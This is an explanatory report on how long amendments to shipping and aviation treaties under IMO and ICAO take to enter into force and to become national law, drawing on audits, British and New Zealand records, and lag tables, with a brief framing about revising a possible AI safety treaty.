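# How long international technical amendments take to become national law, and what that means for updating an AI treaty

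## What has to happen before an international amendment binds a company?

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) are the United Nations agencies for shipping and civil aviation. Governments meet there to agree on common technical rules, such as what data a ship must record about its fuel and what training an air traffic controller needs. Most of these rules are in annexes to a few treaties, and the agencies often amend the annexes to keep up with new equipment and fix gaps that accidents expose. Both agencies use tacit acceptance, so they don't have to wait for each government to ratify each change. An amendment binds every party that does not object by a deadline, unless enough parties object to block it.

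Tacit acceptance fixes the date on which an amendment binds states. But shipping companies and airlines are bound by national law, which a government may not have changed by then. So a rule can be in force between governments while companies in a given country have no duty to follow it. The same gap could arise under an AI safety treaty whose technical thresholds needed regular revision. It has existed in shipping and aviation for decades, and records from both industries make it possible to measure.

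Two of the relevant treaties concern ships, and IMO committees amend both. The *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS Convention)* (1974) covers construction, fire protection, life-saving equipment, radio and navigation, and 162 states had ratified it by May 2016. The other is MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (1973). The Chicago Convention of 1944 covers aircraft. It created ICAO and made its Council responsible for adopting standards.

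### One amendment from the vote to the penalty

A recent amendment to SOLAS shows the order of events. Since 1 January 2026, the master of every ship involved in the loss of freight containers has had to report it to nearby ships, the nearest coastal state and the flag state, where the ship is registered. The flag state must then tell IMO. IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* lists the details the master must give, including the position and the number of containers lost.

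The Maritime Safety Committee, the IMO body responsible for SOLAS, adopted the text by vote in May 2024. States could then reject the amendment during an objection window that closed on 1 July 2025. It entered into force six months later, meaning that it began to bind states under international law. The time from adoption to entry into force is the international interval, which here lasted about nineteen months.

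The domestic lag is the time from the end of the international interval until national law binds the ships, airlines or companies concerned. For the 2026 amendments, it began on 1 January 2026. In Malaysia, for example, the amendments bind the state but create no rights or duties in the courts until Parliament or the responsible minister acts, according to a Global Law Experts guide for shipping lawyers and their clients. Parliament or the minister has to write the international rule into national statutes or regulations, a step called transposition. Until then, a Malaysian prosecutor cannot charge a ship's master for failing to report lost containers unless an older law covers the case.

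The last event is the first inspection or penalty. Officials of the flag state or the port state, the state whose port the ship visits, may inspect the ship. The two states may have transposed the amendment at different times, so a shipping company can face a new rule in a foreign port before its own government has put it into national law.

Let A be the date of adoption, E the end of the international interval, and N the date the rule binds companies under national law. The international interval is E − A, the domestic lag is N − E, and the total time a company has between the vote and being bound is N − A. A government that drafts its regulations while the objection window is still open can bring N forward to E, reducing the lag to zero. Neither shipping treaty stops a government from legislating even earlier.

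### How SOLAS and MARPOL amendments enter into force

SOLAS has a slow amendment procedure and a quick one. The articles of the convention and the first chapter of its annex change only when two thirds of the contracting governments expressly accept the change. The 1960 version of SOLAS required this for all amendments, which then took effect twelve months after the last necessary acceptance. The 1974 version introduced the quick procedure for the rest of the annex, which contains nearly all the technical rules. Under that procedure, governments that do not object are counted as accepting.

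The rules are in Article VIII, which South Africa prints in full as a schedule to its *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*. IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before the committee considers it. Every contracting government may take part, whether or not it is a member of IMO. Adoption requires two thirds of the governments present and voting, with at least a third of all contracting governments present. The amendment then counts as accepted two years after IMO communicates it to governments, unless the committee votes by two thirds for a different period of at least one year. It enters into force six months after acceptance. The total time from communication to entry into force is therefore thirty months by default and eighteen at minimum.

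An amendment is blocked for everyone if more than one third of the contracting governments object. It is also blocked if the governments objecting have merchant fleets that together make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, so a few states with very large registers can stop a change that most governments want. With the 162 parties of 2016, the first test needed 55 objections. Adoption could take fewer votes, since 54 governments made a quorum and 36 of them could carry the text. Absent governments then counted as accepting the amendment unless they objected.

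The committee does not have to set an early date for acceptance. In May 2016, at its ninety-sixth session, it adopted a set of SOLAS amendments and set the date of acceptance at 1 July 2019, according to the resolution published by the UK government (2020). The objection window lasted more than three years, and the amendments entered into force on 1 January 2020.

MARPOL amendments can enter into force slightly sooner. Article 16, which South Africa reproduces in its *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986*, sets a minimum of ten months for the objection window and adds the same six months before entry into force, so the process takes at least sixteen months in all. One third of the parties (SOLAS requires more than a third) or parties with half the world's tonnage can block an amendment. When the committee adopts a change to an annex, it may also require express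 acceptance by two thirds of the parties, whose fleets must again make up half the world's tonnage. Express acceptance lacks the speed of the tacit procedure, and Article 16 does not limit the subjects for which the committee may require it.

In October 2016 IMO's environment committee adopted *MEPC 278(70)*, which set up a system for collecting data on ships' fuel consumption, on almost exactly the minimum timetable. The amendment counted as accepted on 1 September 2017 and entered into force on 1 March 2018. An earlier MARPOL change met no objections, which is the usual outcome. According to the treaty record *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V*, it would have been stopped if a third of the parties, or parties with half the tonnage, had objected by 1 February 2005. The amendments entered into force six months after that deadline.

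An amendment that has entered into force may not apply to existing ships. Under SOLAS, unless the amendment provides otherwise, a structural change applies only to ships whose keels are laid on or after the date of entry into force. Under MARPOL, the first test is the date of the building contract. Even when a government legislates on time, such standards spread slowly, as owners replace their fleets. This delay comes from the treaty and is not part of the domestic lag.

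### Why an ICAO amendment has two dates

Under Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, states agree to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts and amends international standards for that purpose. Under Article 90, two thirds of ICAO's Council must vote for an amendment. The Council has 36 members, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2020), so 24 votes are enough. The amendment then goes to all the contracting states and becomes effective within three months, or after a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of the states register their disapproval in the meantime.

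Blocking an amendment is harder at ICAO than at IMO because more than half of the states must object, regardless of the size of their airlines. The treaty also sets no firm minimum for the objection window, since an amendment takes effect within three months unless the Council extends the period. To fill this gap, the ICAO Assembly, in which all member states sit, has adopted a policy that countries should have a full three months to notify disapproval and that the Council should allow for the time letters take in each direction. The policy appears in the resolution text attached to the United States' *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*, a working paper for the 2022 Assembly.

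An ICAO amendment does not bind an airline or a control tower just by becoming effective. The Council also sets an applicability date, from which ICAO expects states to apply the amended standard. The international interval for ICAO standards ends on that later date.

A small amendment from 2025 gives the full calendar. Annex 11 to the Chicago Convention contains the standards for air traffic services, and its Amendment 54 added a definition of a meteorological service provider and tidied some references. The Council adopted it on 2 April 2025. On 17 April the Secretary General sent governments the letter published as ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 54 to Annex 11* (2025), with three deadlines:

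- before 4 August 2025, notify any disapproval;
- before 27 October 2025, notify any differences that will remain between national rules or practices and the annex, and say when they will end;
- on 27 November 2025, the amendment becomes applicable.

A government that disapproved of nothing did not need to reply to the first request, because ICAO treats silence as the absence of disapproval. ICAO's *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (2025) confirms that the amendment became effective on 4 August. Governments had 124 days from adoption to object, or 109 from the date of the letter. The whole international stage took 239 days, just under eight months.

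The October deadline gives states more time than the treaty does. Under Article 38, a state that does not amend its own rules to match an amended standard must notify the Council within sixty days of the amendment's adoption, or say what it proposes to do. For Amendment 54, that period would have ended on 1 June 2025. ICAO gave governments nearly five months more, which makes sense if the purpose is to learn what national rules will be on the day the standard applies, since few ministries could have said in June.

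ICAO attached to the amendment a list of the steps a state must take at home. The state must identify the rule-making process it needs, draw up an implementation plan, draft the changes to its regulations and formally adopt them. If differences remain, it files them with ICAO and publishes the significant ones for pilots and operators. Then it trains its staff. ICAO expected all this to take states and industry less than a year and foresaw no significant change to national regulations. Even an amendment about definitions could therefore lag in national law, since "less than a year" can be longer than eight months.

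Larger changes get more time. The Council adopted a revision of the safety management standards on 23 June 2025, and ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) gave states until 4 November 2025 to disapprove and until 26 October 2026 to file differences. The revision became applicable on 26 November 2026. One amendment can also have several applicability dates. Most of the 2025 changes to the aerodrome design standards applied from that November, but those on obstacle limitation surfaces, which limit how high objects may rise around a runway, apply only from 21 November 2030.

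| Amendment | Adoption | Objection window closes | Entry into force or applicability | International interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS changes from the committee's 96th session | May 2016 | 1 July 2019 | 1 January 2020 | about 43 months |
| MARPOL, fuel consumption data | October 2016 | 1 September 2017 | 1 March 2018 | about 16 months |
| SOLAS, reports of lost containers | May 2024 | 1 July 2025 | 1 January 2026 | about 19 months |
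| ICAO Annex 11, Amendment 54 | 2 April 2025 | 4 August 2025 | 27 November 2025 | about 8 months |
| ICAO Annex 19, Amendment 2 | 23 June 2025 | 4 November 2025 | 26 November 2026 | about 17 months |

All of these intervals start at the vote, which comes late in the rulemaking process. ICAO's technical commission first reviewed the proposal behind Amendment 54 on 24 November 2022. ICAO consulted governments in January 2023, and the commission finished its review in June 2024 after receiving 79 replies, 74 of them from states. The Council voted almost ten months later. Drafting and consultation took more than three times as long as the international interval, so governments that followed the process had well over two years' notice of what they would have to transpose.

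### Why the treaty reaches the state first

A treaty is a promise between states, and so are its amendments. Under Article I of the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS Convention)*, governments undertake to promulgate "all laws, decrees, orders and regulations" needed to give it full effect. Even where an amendment describes what a ship's master shall do, the obligation to the other governments falls on the flag state.

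Each country's constitution determines how an international commitment becomes a duty for a private company. Lawyers sort constitutions into two broad types, dualist and monist. Dualist systems, such as those of Malaysia and the United Kingdom, treat international and national law as separate, so a treaty has no effect in the courts until the legislature or a minister enacts it. In a monist system, a treaty that binds the state becomes part of national law without separate enactment, usually once the government has published it. In the Netherlands, the standard example, Article 93 of the constitution makes treaty provisions binding on everyone after publication, if their content allows it.

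That condition matters a great deal for technical rules. Lawyers call a treaty provision self-executing when a court can apply it as it stands. A ban on a named substance might qualify. A rule that equipment must satisfy the national administration does not, because somebody has to decide what satisfies it. The shipping treaties also don't set the fine for a breach or name the officials who may board the ship, so even a monist country needs legislation before it can punish anyone. It therefore has little advantage over a dualist country except on a few provisions.

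IMO considers that its conventions need national law in every country. The International Maritime Law Institute, which IMO runs in Malta, started a course for legislative drafters from the premise that the conventions are not self-executing (IMLI, 2025). At another course there in January 2026, IMO said that its conventions "do not take effect automatically" and that governments have to transpose them into national law and enforce them.

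Few governments pass an act of parliament for every amendment. Instead, an act sets out the main duties, creates the offences and gives a minister or an agency the power to make detailed rules, which contain the technical content. These rules are called delegated or subordinate legislation, and in Britain they usually take the form of statutory instruments made by ministers. IMO teaches drafters to make the same split, putting some treaty provisions in principal legislation and technical regulations in subordinate legislation.

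The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Adoption of Amendment 55 to Annex 11* (2026), a notice about the amendment that followed the meteorological one, identifies the regulator's own standards document on air traffic services as the national document it has to change. The fifth edition of that document dated from February. The amendment became effective on 3 August 2026 and applicable on 26 November. A regulator that can reissue such a document has a much shorter process than a ministry that needs time in parliament. Some countries shorten the process further with ambulatory references, clauses that refer to an international text as amended from time to time, so that later amendments apply without new legislation.

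A minister can make rules only within the powers that the act delegates. An amendment that covers a new subject or calls for a new kind of penalty may fall outside those powers, and the government then needs a new act.

None of these difficulties excuses a state from its obligations to other states. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* requires parties to perform a treaty in force in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from invoking internal law to justify a failure to perform. A state therefore cannot defend a delay by pointing to a full parliamentary calendar or an old statute that lacks the necessary power. The one exception, in Article 46, allows a state in rare cases to argue that it consented to the treaty in manifest violation of a fundamental national rule about who can conclude treaties. This does not help a government that joined SOLAS properly and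 later fell behind with its amendments.

### Objecting, deferring and falling behind

An amendment may be missing from a company's national law because the government used a right to opt out, or because it let the deadline for doing so pass, became bound and then failed to legislate. The company's duties at home are the same in both cases, but the state's legal position differs, and so does what other governments know about the state's ships.

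A government that did not want to be bound by the container rule could have objected in writing to IMO before 1 July 2025. The amendment would then not have entered into force for that government, which could fail to legislate without breaching any obligation. But under SOLAS, other governments that have accepted an amendment need not recognise an objector's ship certificates so far as the certificates relate to the matter the amendment covers. This sanction has little effect when the amendment is a reporting duty, as the container rule is. For an amendment about lifeboats or fire pumps, it could cause trouble for the objector's ships in every foreign port, and an owner might well decide to comply even if the flag state had objected.

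SOLAS also offers a milder option, which lets a government lawfully delay an amendment at home. Before the amendment enters into force, the government may give notice that it exempts itself from applying it for up to one year, or longer if the committee allowed for that by a two-thirds vote at adoption. Other governments must keep recognising its certificates. For the container rule, the notice had to reach IMO by the end of 2025, and the exemption could have lasted until 1 January 2027.

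A party to MARPOL may notify IMO, at any time before an annex amendment enters into force, that the amendment will need its express approval. The amendment then does not bind that party until it approves. MARPOL has no fixed one-year deferral, and Article 16 sets no deadline for the approval. A party that declines an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment only.

Aviation gives states more leeway. A state that cannot or will not match a standard files a difference, which is a notice to ICAO that its national rules or practices depart from the standard. ICAO then passes the information to the other states. Disapproving of an amendment does not count as filing a difference, so a government that votes against an amendment in August and loses must still file a difference in October if it does not intend to comply. In its letter on Amendment 54, ICAO says the standards have "conditional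 binding force", meaning that they bind a state to the extent that it has not notified a difference.

The European Union openly uses ICAO's procedure for filing differences to cover the time it needs for its own legislation. In 2020 the European Commission reviewed a batch of new ICAO amendments and proposed what the Union should tell ICAO about each. It expected to bring many of the changes to the standards on aviation weather services into EU regulations by the third quarter of 2021, and proposed filing differences until then. It also proposed a difference on a new requirement that aircraft carry a certified summary of certain agreements between states. In that case it did not plan to change EU law at all, because it thought the paperwork would burden operators without helping safety. The procedure thus allows states to delay an amendment or decline it, and lets other states know which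 they are doing.

A filed difference still has consequences. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, states must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if the requirements for issuing them meet or exceed the international minimum. Under Articles 39 and 40, an aircraft that fell short of an airworthiness standard when it was certified must have its shortcomings listed on its certificate, and it needs permission to enter another country.

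If a government lets the objection window close, gives no notice of exemption, and has no regulation ready when the container rule enters into force on 1 January 2026, it is in breach of its promise to legislate. IMO has no record of the breach, because it circulates the objections and exemptions that governments send in, and this government sent none. Article VIII gives other states no ground for refusing the government's certificates. In aviation, such a government would commit two breaches, because it must also notify ICAO that its rules differ from the standard.

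A lawful delay takes only one letter, but many governments that default probably never made a choice. To send the letter in time, someone in the ministry has to read the amendment, compare it with national law and see the problem before the deadline. Administrations that lack people to draft regulations are likely to lack people for this too. IMO acknowledges that small island states and the least developed countries in particular struggle to keep up with amendments adopted by tacit acceptance, and it reports that its audits have found incomplete or missing implementing legislation in many countries.

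## How late are states in writing IMO amendments into law?

IMO audits its member states to check how well they carry out its treaties, including whether they have written the rules into national law. The audits began in 2006 for states that volunteered. IMO then amended SOLAS, MARPOL and several other treaties to make audits compulsory from January 2016, and by June 2026 it had audited 168 states. The audits found gaps in national legislation almost everywhere. Their reports contain few dates, so evidence of how late states are has to come from countries with usable records of their own, such as Britain and New Zealand.

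### How an audit works

Auditors measure each state against the IMO Instruments Implementation Code (III Code), which sets out what a maritime administration needs to meet its treaty obligations. Governments nominate the auditors, and IMO's Secretary-General runs the scheme. Each state has to help the auditors and then carry out a programme of corrections. According to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*, IMO releases an audit report only as far as the audited state authorises, and it keeps its periodic summaries of the results anonymous.

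IMO's public *Audit of New Zealand* describes how three auditors from Singapore, Japan and the IMO Secretariat examined the country's maritime administration in September 2022. Officials had filled in a questionnaire the month before. The auditors interviewed staff, went through records and databases, and read the national legislation to see whether it gave the force of law to eight agreements: SOLAS and its 1988 protocol, MARPOL, and the agreements on seafarers' training, collisions, tonnage and load lines (the limits on how deeply a ship may be loaded).

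An auditor records a finding when evidence shows that a state has not met an obligation, and an observation for a lesser weakness. New Zealand received a finding because two sets of SOLAS amendments were missing from its law, and an observation because its ministries and agencies had no common strategy for carrying out IMO treaties.

### What the auditors found

IMO counted 1,167 findings in the first 68 audits, from 2016 to 2019, or about 17 per state. Of those audits, 65 had findings or observations about legislation, and IMO said one of the main difficulties was that states were late to promulgate amendments adopted by tacit acceptance.

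The 65 of 68 states with findings about legislation were not necessarily late with an amendment. Such a finding can also concern a law that was incomplete from the start, for example because it never settled a detail that the treaty leaves "to the satisfaction of the Administration". IMO members evidently find these details hard to settle. InterManager, the ship managers' trade association, reports in *IMO Sub Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments* (2026) that a meeting in July 2026 set up a group to list all such provisions and write guidance on them.

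The summary reports list only one audit for 2020 and two for 2021, when the pandemic restricted travel. IMO analysed 82 audits in a May 2024 paper, and a seventh summary report that October added nine more from 2022 and 2023. By July 2026 the analysis covered nine summary reports and 112 audits.

Bureau Veritas, a classification society that surveys and certifies ships, follows IMO meetings for its clients. Its *III 12 Summary Report* (2026) gives the main results of that larger analysis. Auditors most often recorded breaches of SOLAS Article I, in which governments promise to pass the laws the treaty needs; MARPOL's equivalent first article; and the duty to send IMO information about seafarers' training. Bureau Veritas takes this pattern as a sign that national legislation was absent or inadequate.

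The analysis sorts the root causes into four groups and gives a leading cause for each:

- for policies and procedures, a lack of policies (60.1%);
- for legislation, absent national provisions (54.5%);
- for implementation, a lack of technical capability (47.5%);
- for management, a lack of resources (33.3%).

These figures add up to far more than 100%, so each is probably a share of the causes within its own group. The legislation figure explains little, since missing law is barely distinct from the failure to apply the law. The lack of policies is more informative, because a ministry with no procedure for tracking amendments will miss some even if it has competent lawyers. The audited states also identify their own root causes, and a government may find it easier to report a staff shortage than to admit that it gave the work low priority.

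Bureau Veritas reports that 52% of enforcement shortcomings came from missing enforcement measures, 17.4% from ineffective control and monitoring, and 14.2% from a lack of qualified and trained staff. In New Zealand, breaking a maritime rule is an offence under the main shipping act, and separate regulations set the penalties. A state that writes the rule into law but leaves out the offence or the penalty cannot punish those who break it.

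The first round of audits was due to end in December 2025 but finished six months late. IMO says the 168 audited states make up 94% of its membership. The analysis does not yet include 56 of those audits, a third of the total. IMO plans to start the second round in July 2027 and to add continuous monitoring, with audit priorities based on risk.

### Why the audits give no figure in months

Auditors record a finding when an amendment is missing from national law, whether it is one month or fifteen years late. The number of findings therefore cannot show the average delay.

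The timing of the audits also affects which delays they catch. In the first round, each state had one audit in about ten years. An amendment that stays out of national law for five years has a good chance of being missing when the auditors arrive, while they will usually not catch one that is two months late. Long delays are therefore over-represented among the amendments that auditors find missing. However, states know months ahead that an audit is coming, which gives them some time to write overdue amendments into law first. New Zealand, for example, signed its agreement with IMO in April 2022, five months before the auditors arrived.

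IMO could work out the dates itself if governments sent it their legislation, as the treaties require, but many don't. An audit of New Zealand found that the country had no system for tracking what it had to report and had failed to send IMO some of its laws and regulations. The new monitoring could come closer to measuring delay if IMO uses it to collect the date of each national rule.

### Thirteen overdue instruments in Britain

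British dates are available because the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, which examines the regulations that ministers lay before Parliament, kept asking for them. In 2021 it pressed the Department for Transport about shipping rules that had become international obligations years earlier but were still not British law. The department reviewed its files and identified 13 overdue statutory instruments needed to meet international obligations.

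The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *22nd Report of Session 2022–23* (2022) lists their titles, most of which correspond to chapters of SOLAS. They cover ship construction, fire protection, radio, cargoes, dangerous goods, high-speed craft, bulk carriers, nuclear ships, polar waters, air pollution, seafarers' training and entry into enclosed spaces such as cargo tanks. Britain had older regulations on many of these subjects, so a shipowner might have been bound by British fire safety law that followed an outdated version of the international standard.

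The thirteen instruments contained far more than thirteen amendments. The Merchant Shipping (Fire Protection) Regulations 2023 alone took in 20 IMO resolutions agreed since 2003. On the usual SOLAS timetables, an amendment agreed in 2003 would have bound Britain between mid-2004 and about mid-2006, so the domestic lag for the oldest mandatory changes in the set was more than sixteen years. The lag for the newest was much shorter, and a single figure for the whole instrument would hide this difference.

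The Polar Code, IMO's set of safety and pollution rules for ships in Arctic and Antarctic waters, is a simpler case because it was new. It became mandatory under SOLAS and MARPOL on 1 January 2017, and the British regulations date from 2021, a lag of between four and five years. The code introduced a whole body of requirements for a particular kind of voyage, so implementing it took more than updating a few paragraphs in existing regulations. But the government had known the text since IMO adopted it, well before 2017.

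### Why the published counts differ

In October 2021 the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee questioned Robert Courts, the minister responsible for shipping, and the numbers caused some confusion. Courts said that 33 pieces of maritime regulation remained to be done, "of which 20 are outstanding and 13 are backlog", and that there were seven domestic matters (*Oral evidence*, 2021). The chair had counted ten in a letter from July.

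The figure of 33 looks like double counting. The department's list from December 2022 contains 20 instruments, of which 13 are international, so Courts seems to have added the 13 to a total that already included them. Another of the minister's answers supports this reading. It gave 29 outstanding instruments for the whole department: 20 for shipping, five for roads, two for aviation and two for rail. The July letter listed ten proposed instruments, only some of them overdue under international law, and did not identify which.

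Part of the difference comes from how "backlog" was used. Courts used it only for international rules that Britain had not put into law by the required date. The committee was also interested in late domestic measures, including safety recommendations from accident investigators. The department later labelled all 20 instruments "maritime backlog" and the first 13 of them "international backlog" as well.

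For measuring delay against a treaty obligation, 13 is the right number. The list of 20 also includes regulations on ships' ballast water, which can carry foreign species from one sea to another. These regulations implement an international convention, but they are not among the 13 because Britain had promised to join the convention and had not yet done so. A state cannot be late in applying a treaty it has not joined, so the domestic lag as defined here was zero, even if the wait seemed long to shipping companies or environmental groups.

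### Two years for one instrument

Courts, the minister in charge, told the committee that a maritime instrument takes about two years to go from first announcement to the statute book. When a member asked whether this was the average, he said it was a personal estimate, not a scientific finding. It is still the only figure from him for the whole process, but he was under criticism for delay and so had a motive to make the process sound long.

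Courts said that most of the estimated two years went on policy work before drafting began, and that the legislative process itself was not the slow part. Specialists worked out what a technical rule would require in Britain, economists assessed its cost, and lawyers considered how it fitted with existing law. The worst shortages were of policy analysts and lawyers. The department had recently hired three more maritime lawyers and some economists, and Courts thought that more people in these jobs would bring quicker results.

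If the two-year estimate is right, a department that starts on the day of the IMO vote will still miss the earliest date SOLAS allows for entry into force, which is about eighteen months after the vote. To be on time, it would have to start while IMO was still negotiating the text.

An aviation case that the committee examined on the same day suggests how long the early stage can take. After an accident in January 2013, investigators recommended in September 2014 that Britain require people to report new obstacles in the airspace, such as tall cranes. The department accepted the recommendation within three months. It then consulted other bodies, including the Ministry of Defence and the national mapping agency, and decided to make an order only in April 2019, 55 months after the recommendation. The order followed about two years later, in 2021. Courts, who was not in office at the time, suspected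 that the department had sent letters and waited a long while for replies. The recommendation was mainly domestic and did not follow from an IMO vote, but the same department handled the shipping rules.

The minister denied that anyone had thought the shipping rules unimportant, but other work came first. While Britain belonged to the European Union, the European Commission could bring infringement proceedings against it for failing to apply EU law, and the minister said this had naturally affected priorities. IMO has no such power, so a department with too few lawyers had good reason to put them to work on EU legislation. Preparations for leaving the EU, and then the pandemic, took up more of the lawyers' time.

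Leaving the EU also made it slower to change some old shipping regulations that had been amended under the act giving effect to EU membership. Ministers now had to publish a draft for 28 days, lay it before Parliament and then win a vote in both Houses. Three of the 13 overdue instruments, including the one on fire protection, went through this process. A few weeks of publication cannot explain a lag of several years, but each extra step could cause further delay.

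Turnover among officials made the delays worse. Courts told the committee that officials and ministers change jobs, and the department had begun training staff from other areas to take over legislative work quickly. It also started sending ministers quarterly reports on the progress of every instrument. Before that, an instrument could be stalled for years without a senior official noticing.

### How the department cleared the list

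Courts had promised to clear the backlog by the end of 2023. By April 2022, four of the 13 instruments were in force. Three more, on nuclear ships, high-speed craft and bulk carriers, were due to take effect within two weeks of each other in December 2022. At that point, two others were before Parliament in draft or soon would be, and the remaining four were at earlier stages.

In November 2024 Peter Hendy, a transport minister in a new government, wrote to a member of the House of Lords who had asked whether Britain was now up to date. Hendy (2024) said that all the international measures identified in 2021 were in British law. The department had therefore taken about three years at most to finish 13 instruments, with extra staff and regular questions from Parliament, though some of the amendments in them had waited much longer.

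Hendy's answer covers the list from 2021. On amendments IMO had adopted since then, Hendy writes only that the department works hard to be timely and that "small delays" can occur. The December 2022 progress report gives three examples of amendments that came into force internationally while the department was still working through the older ones.

One of the amendments allowed states to exempt barges with no crew and no engine from some pollution surveys and certificates. It entered into force under MARPOL on 1 November 2022. The department had planned to lay its regulations before Parliament in October so that they would take effect on the same day. National mourning after Queen Elizabeth II's death in September disrupted the timetable, and the new date for laying the regulations was 5 December. Britain would have been on time without this disruption, so the department was able to work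 to an international deadline.

Britain was late in legislating for amendments on the energy efficiency and carbon intensity of ships. IMO adopted them in June 2021 and they entered into force in November 2022. The department had a draft and had consulted the industry, but it did not expect to lay the regulations before Parliament until early 2023. It told the committee by letter that this instrument was not part of the backlog. However, the instrument met the definition of backlog that Courts gave in 2021, because the international date had passed and Britain had not legislated.

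In the third example, ministers lacked the legal power to act. New controls on cybutryne, a chemical in the paint that keeps ships' hulls clean, were to enter into force on 1 January 2023. The department could not make regulations until the Privy Council gave it the power by an order, which was due on 14 December 2022 and would leave eighteen days to make them.

These delays are much shorter than those in the fire protection rules. They suggest that in late 2022 a prepared department could expect to be a few months late, or a few weeks if it was lucky. They do not show how late Britain has been since the committee's pressure eased.

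### New Zealand's delays

New Zealand is a good comparison because its procedure is designed for speed. Its regulator, Maritime New Zealand, regularly reviews IMO amendments and combines many of them into a single "omnibus" package of rule changes. The transport minister signs the package, and Parliament can disallow it but does not have to vote on each amendment. The 2022 auditors wrote that this system allowed the country to transpose amendments "expeditiously".

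The auditors also recorded that SOLAS amendments in force since 1 January 2020 were still not in New Zealand's law in September 2022, more than 32 months later. This is a minimum, because the delay had not ended when the auditors left.

A later omnibus took effect in New Zealand on 1 December 2025. Maritime NZ's *Rule changes come into effect on 1 December 2025* (2025) lists its contents, which include the exemption for barges that Britain had prepared to introduce on time. New Zealand introduced the exemption 37 months after it entered into force internationally in November 2022. It also brought in the MARPOL ban on heavy fuel oil in Arctic waters. That amendment entered into force in November 2022 too, but the ban itself began on 1 July 2024, and measured from that date New Zealand was 17 months late. The omnibus also made a code for approving ballast water equipment mandatory for systems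 installed since 28 October 2020, more than five years earlier.

Even where New Zealand's rules simply refer to a SOLAS text, an amended version becomes part of the rules only after an official notice. One such notice, in the New Zealand Gazette (2025), adopted a revised SOLAS regulation on ship construction from 1 December 2025, though the revision had been in force internationally since 1 January 2024.

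| State and amendment | International date | National law | Domestic lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, oldest mandatory fire protection changes | 2004 to 2006, estimated from adoption in 2003 | 2023 | more than 16 years |
| Britain, Polar Code | 1 January 2017 | 2021 | 48 to 60 months |
| Britain, exemption for unmanned barges | 1 November 2022 | due to be laid 5 December 2022 | at least 1 month |
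| New Zealand, two sets of SOLAS amendments | 1 January 2020 | still missing in September 2022 | more than 32 months |
| New Zealand, ballast water equipment code | applies to systems installed from 28 October 2020 | 1 December 2025 | at least 61 months |
| New Zealand, exemption for unmanned barges | 1 November 2022 | 1 December 2025 | 37 months |
| New Zealand, Arctic heavy fuel oil ban | 1 July 2024, when the ban began | 1 December 2025 | 17 months |
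| New Zealand, revised SOLAS construction regulation | 1 January 2024 | 1 December 2025 | 23 months |

An average of these figures would mean little. Most of the amendments are in the table because somebody noticed they were late or because they were in one package, and amendments that either country transposed on time are missing. However, Britain and New Zealand both have professional maritime administrations that publish their work. The small island states and least developed countries that IMO worries about most may well take longer, but comparable dates for them are hard to find. The table does show that lags of two to five years occur in capable governments, and that much longer ones are possible when nobody is checking.

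The New Zealand package also shows how long the final stages can take. The New Zealand Gazette's *Proposed Maritime Rules Various Amendments 2024* announced a consultation on aligning the rules with IMO conventions, which ran from 22 July to 2 September 2024. It was apparently for this same omnibus. The associate transport minister signed the rules on 8 October 2025, thirteen months after comments closed, and they took effect almost eight weeks later. The process took a little over sixteen months from the start of the consultation, not counting the time officials spent drafting the proposals. This is not far from Courts's estimate of two years, even though an omnibus is supposed to save time.

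Packaging saves work for the minister and Parliament, but even an amendment that would have been simple to pass alone has to wait until the whole package is ready. An amendment that just misses one package has to wait for the next, whatever its date of entry into force. New Zealand has used this method for years. MLAANZ (2015), the maritime law association of Australia and New Zealand, reported an earlier omnibus of tacitly accepted amendments that took effect in April 2015.

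The consequences of a delay depend on what the amendment does. The exemption for barges relaxed a requirement, so the delay could leave New Zealand operators with surveys and certificates that IMO no longer considered necessary. Other items in the package, such as permission to keep pollution records electronically, were also concessions to industry. The new rules also accept more kinds of satellite equipment for distress calls. Maritime NZ had managed without this change by using exemptions, which it said ships with that equipment would no longer need.

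## How late are states in applying ICAO standards?

ICAO has audited governments since 1999, seven years longer than IMO has, and scores how well each one supervises its airlines, airports and air traffic services. The scores contain no dates, so the best evidence of how far states lag is an American rule on cockpit voice recorders, which became binding on airlines more than four years after the date originally set in ICAO's standard. But airlines and some governments complain that ICAO sets dates nobody can meet, however quickly legislators act.

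### How ICAO scores a state

Auditors work through a standard list of questions about a state's laws, its aviation authority and the work of its inspectors. The edition that ICAO used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. Some do not apply everywhere, such as those on aircraft design in a country that builds no aircraft. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* defines the effective implementation score as:

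satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with 700 applicable questions and 490 satisfactory answers scores 70%. Every question counts equally in this overall score, though ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety. If a state cannot produce enough evidence on a question, the auditors record a finding, and the score falls until ICAO has verified a correction. ICAO can check new laws and written procedures from its headquarters, but it usually has to visit a country to check how inspectors work.

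Each question belongs to one of eight critical elements, which ICAO regards as the building blocks of safety oversight. The table gives the average scores of the 159 states that ICAO compared over ten years.

| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary aviation legislation | an aviation act that lets officials inspect and enforce | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Specific operating regulations | detailed national rules that match ICAO's annexes | 65.8% | 74.9% |
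| State system and functions | an authority with defined duties, staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified technical personnel | qualification requirements and training for technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Technical guidance and tools | manuals and equipment for inspectors, guidance for industry | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing and certification | checks before a person or company may operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
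| Surveillance | continuing inspections of those already operating | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolution of safety issues | correction of known problems, with penalties if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

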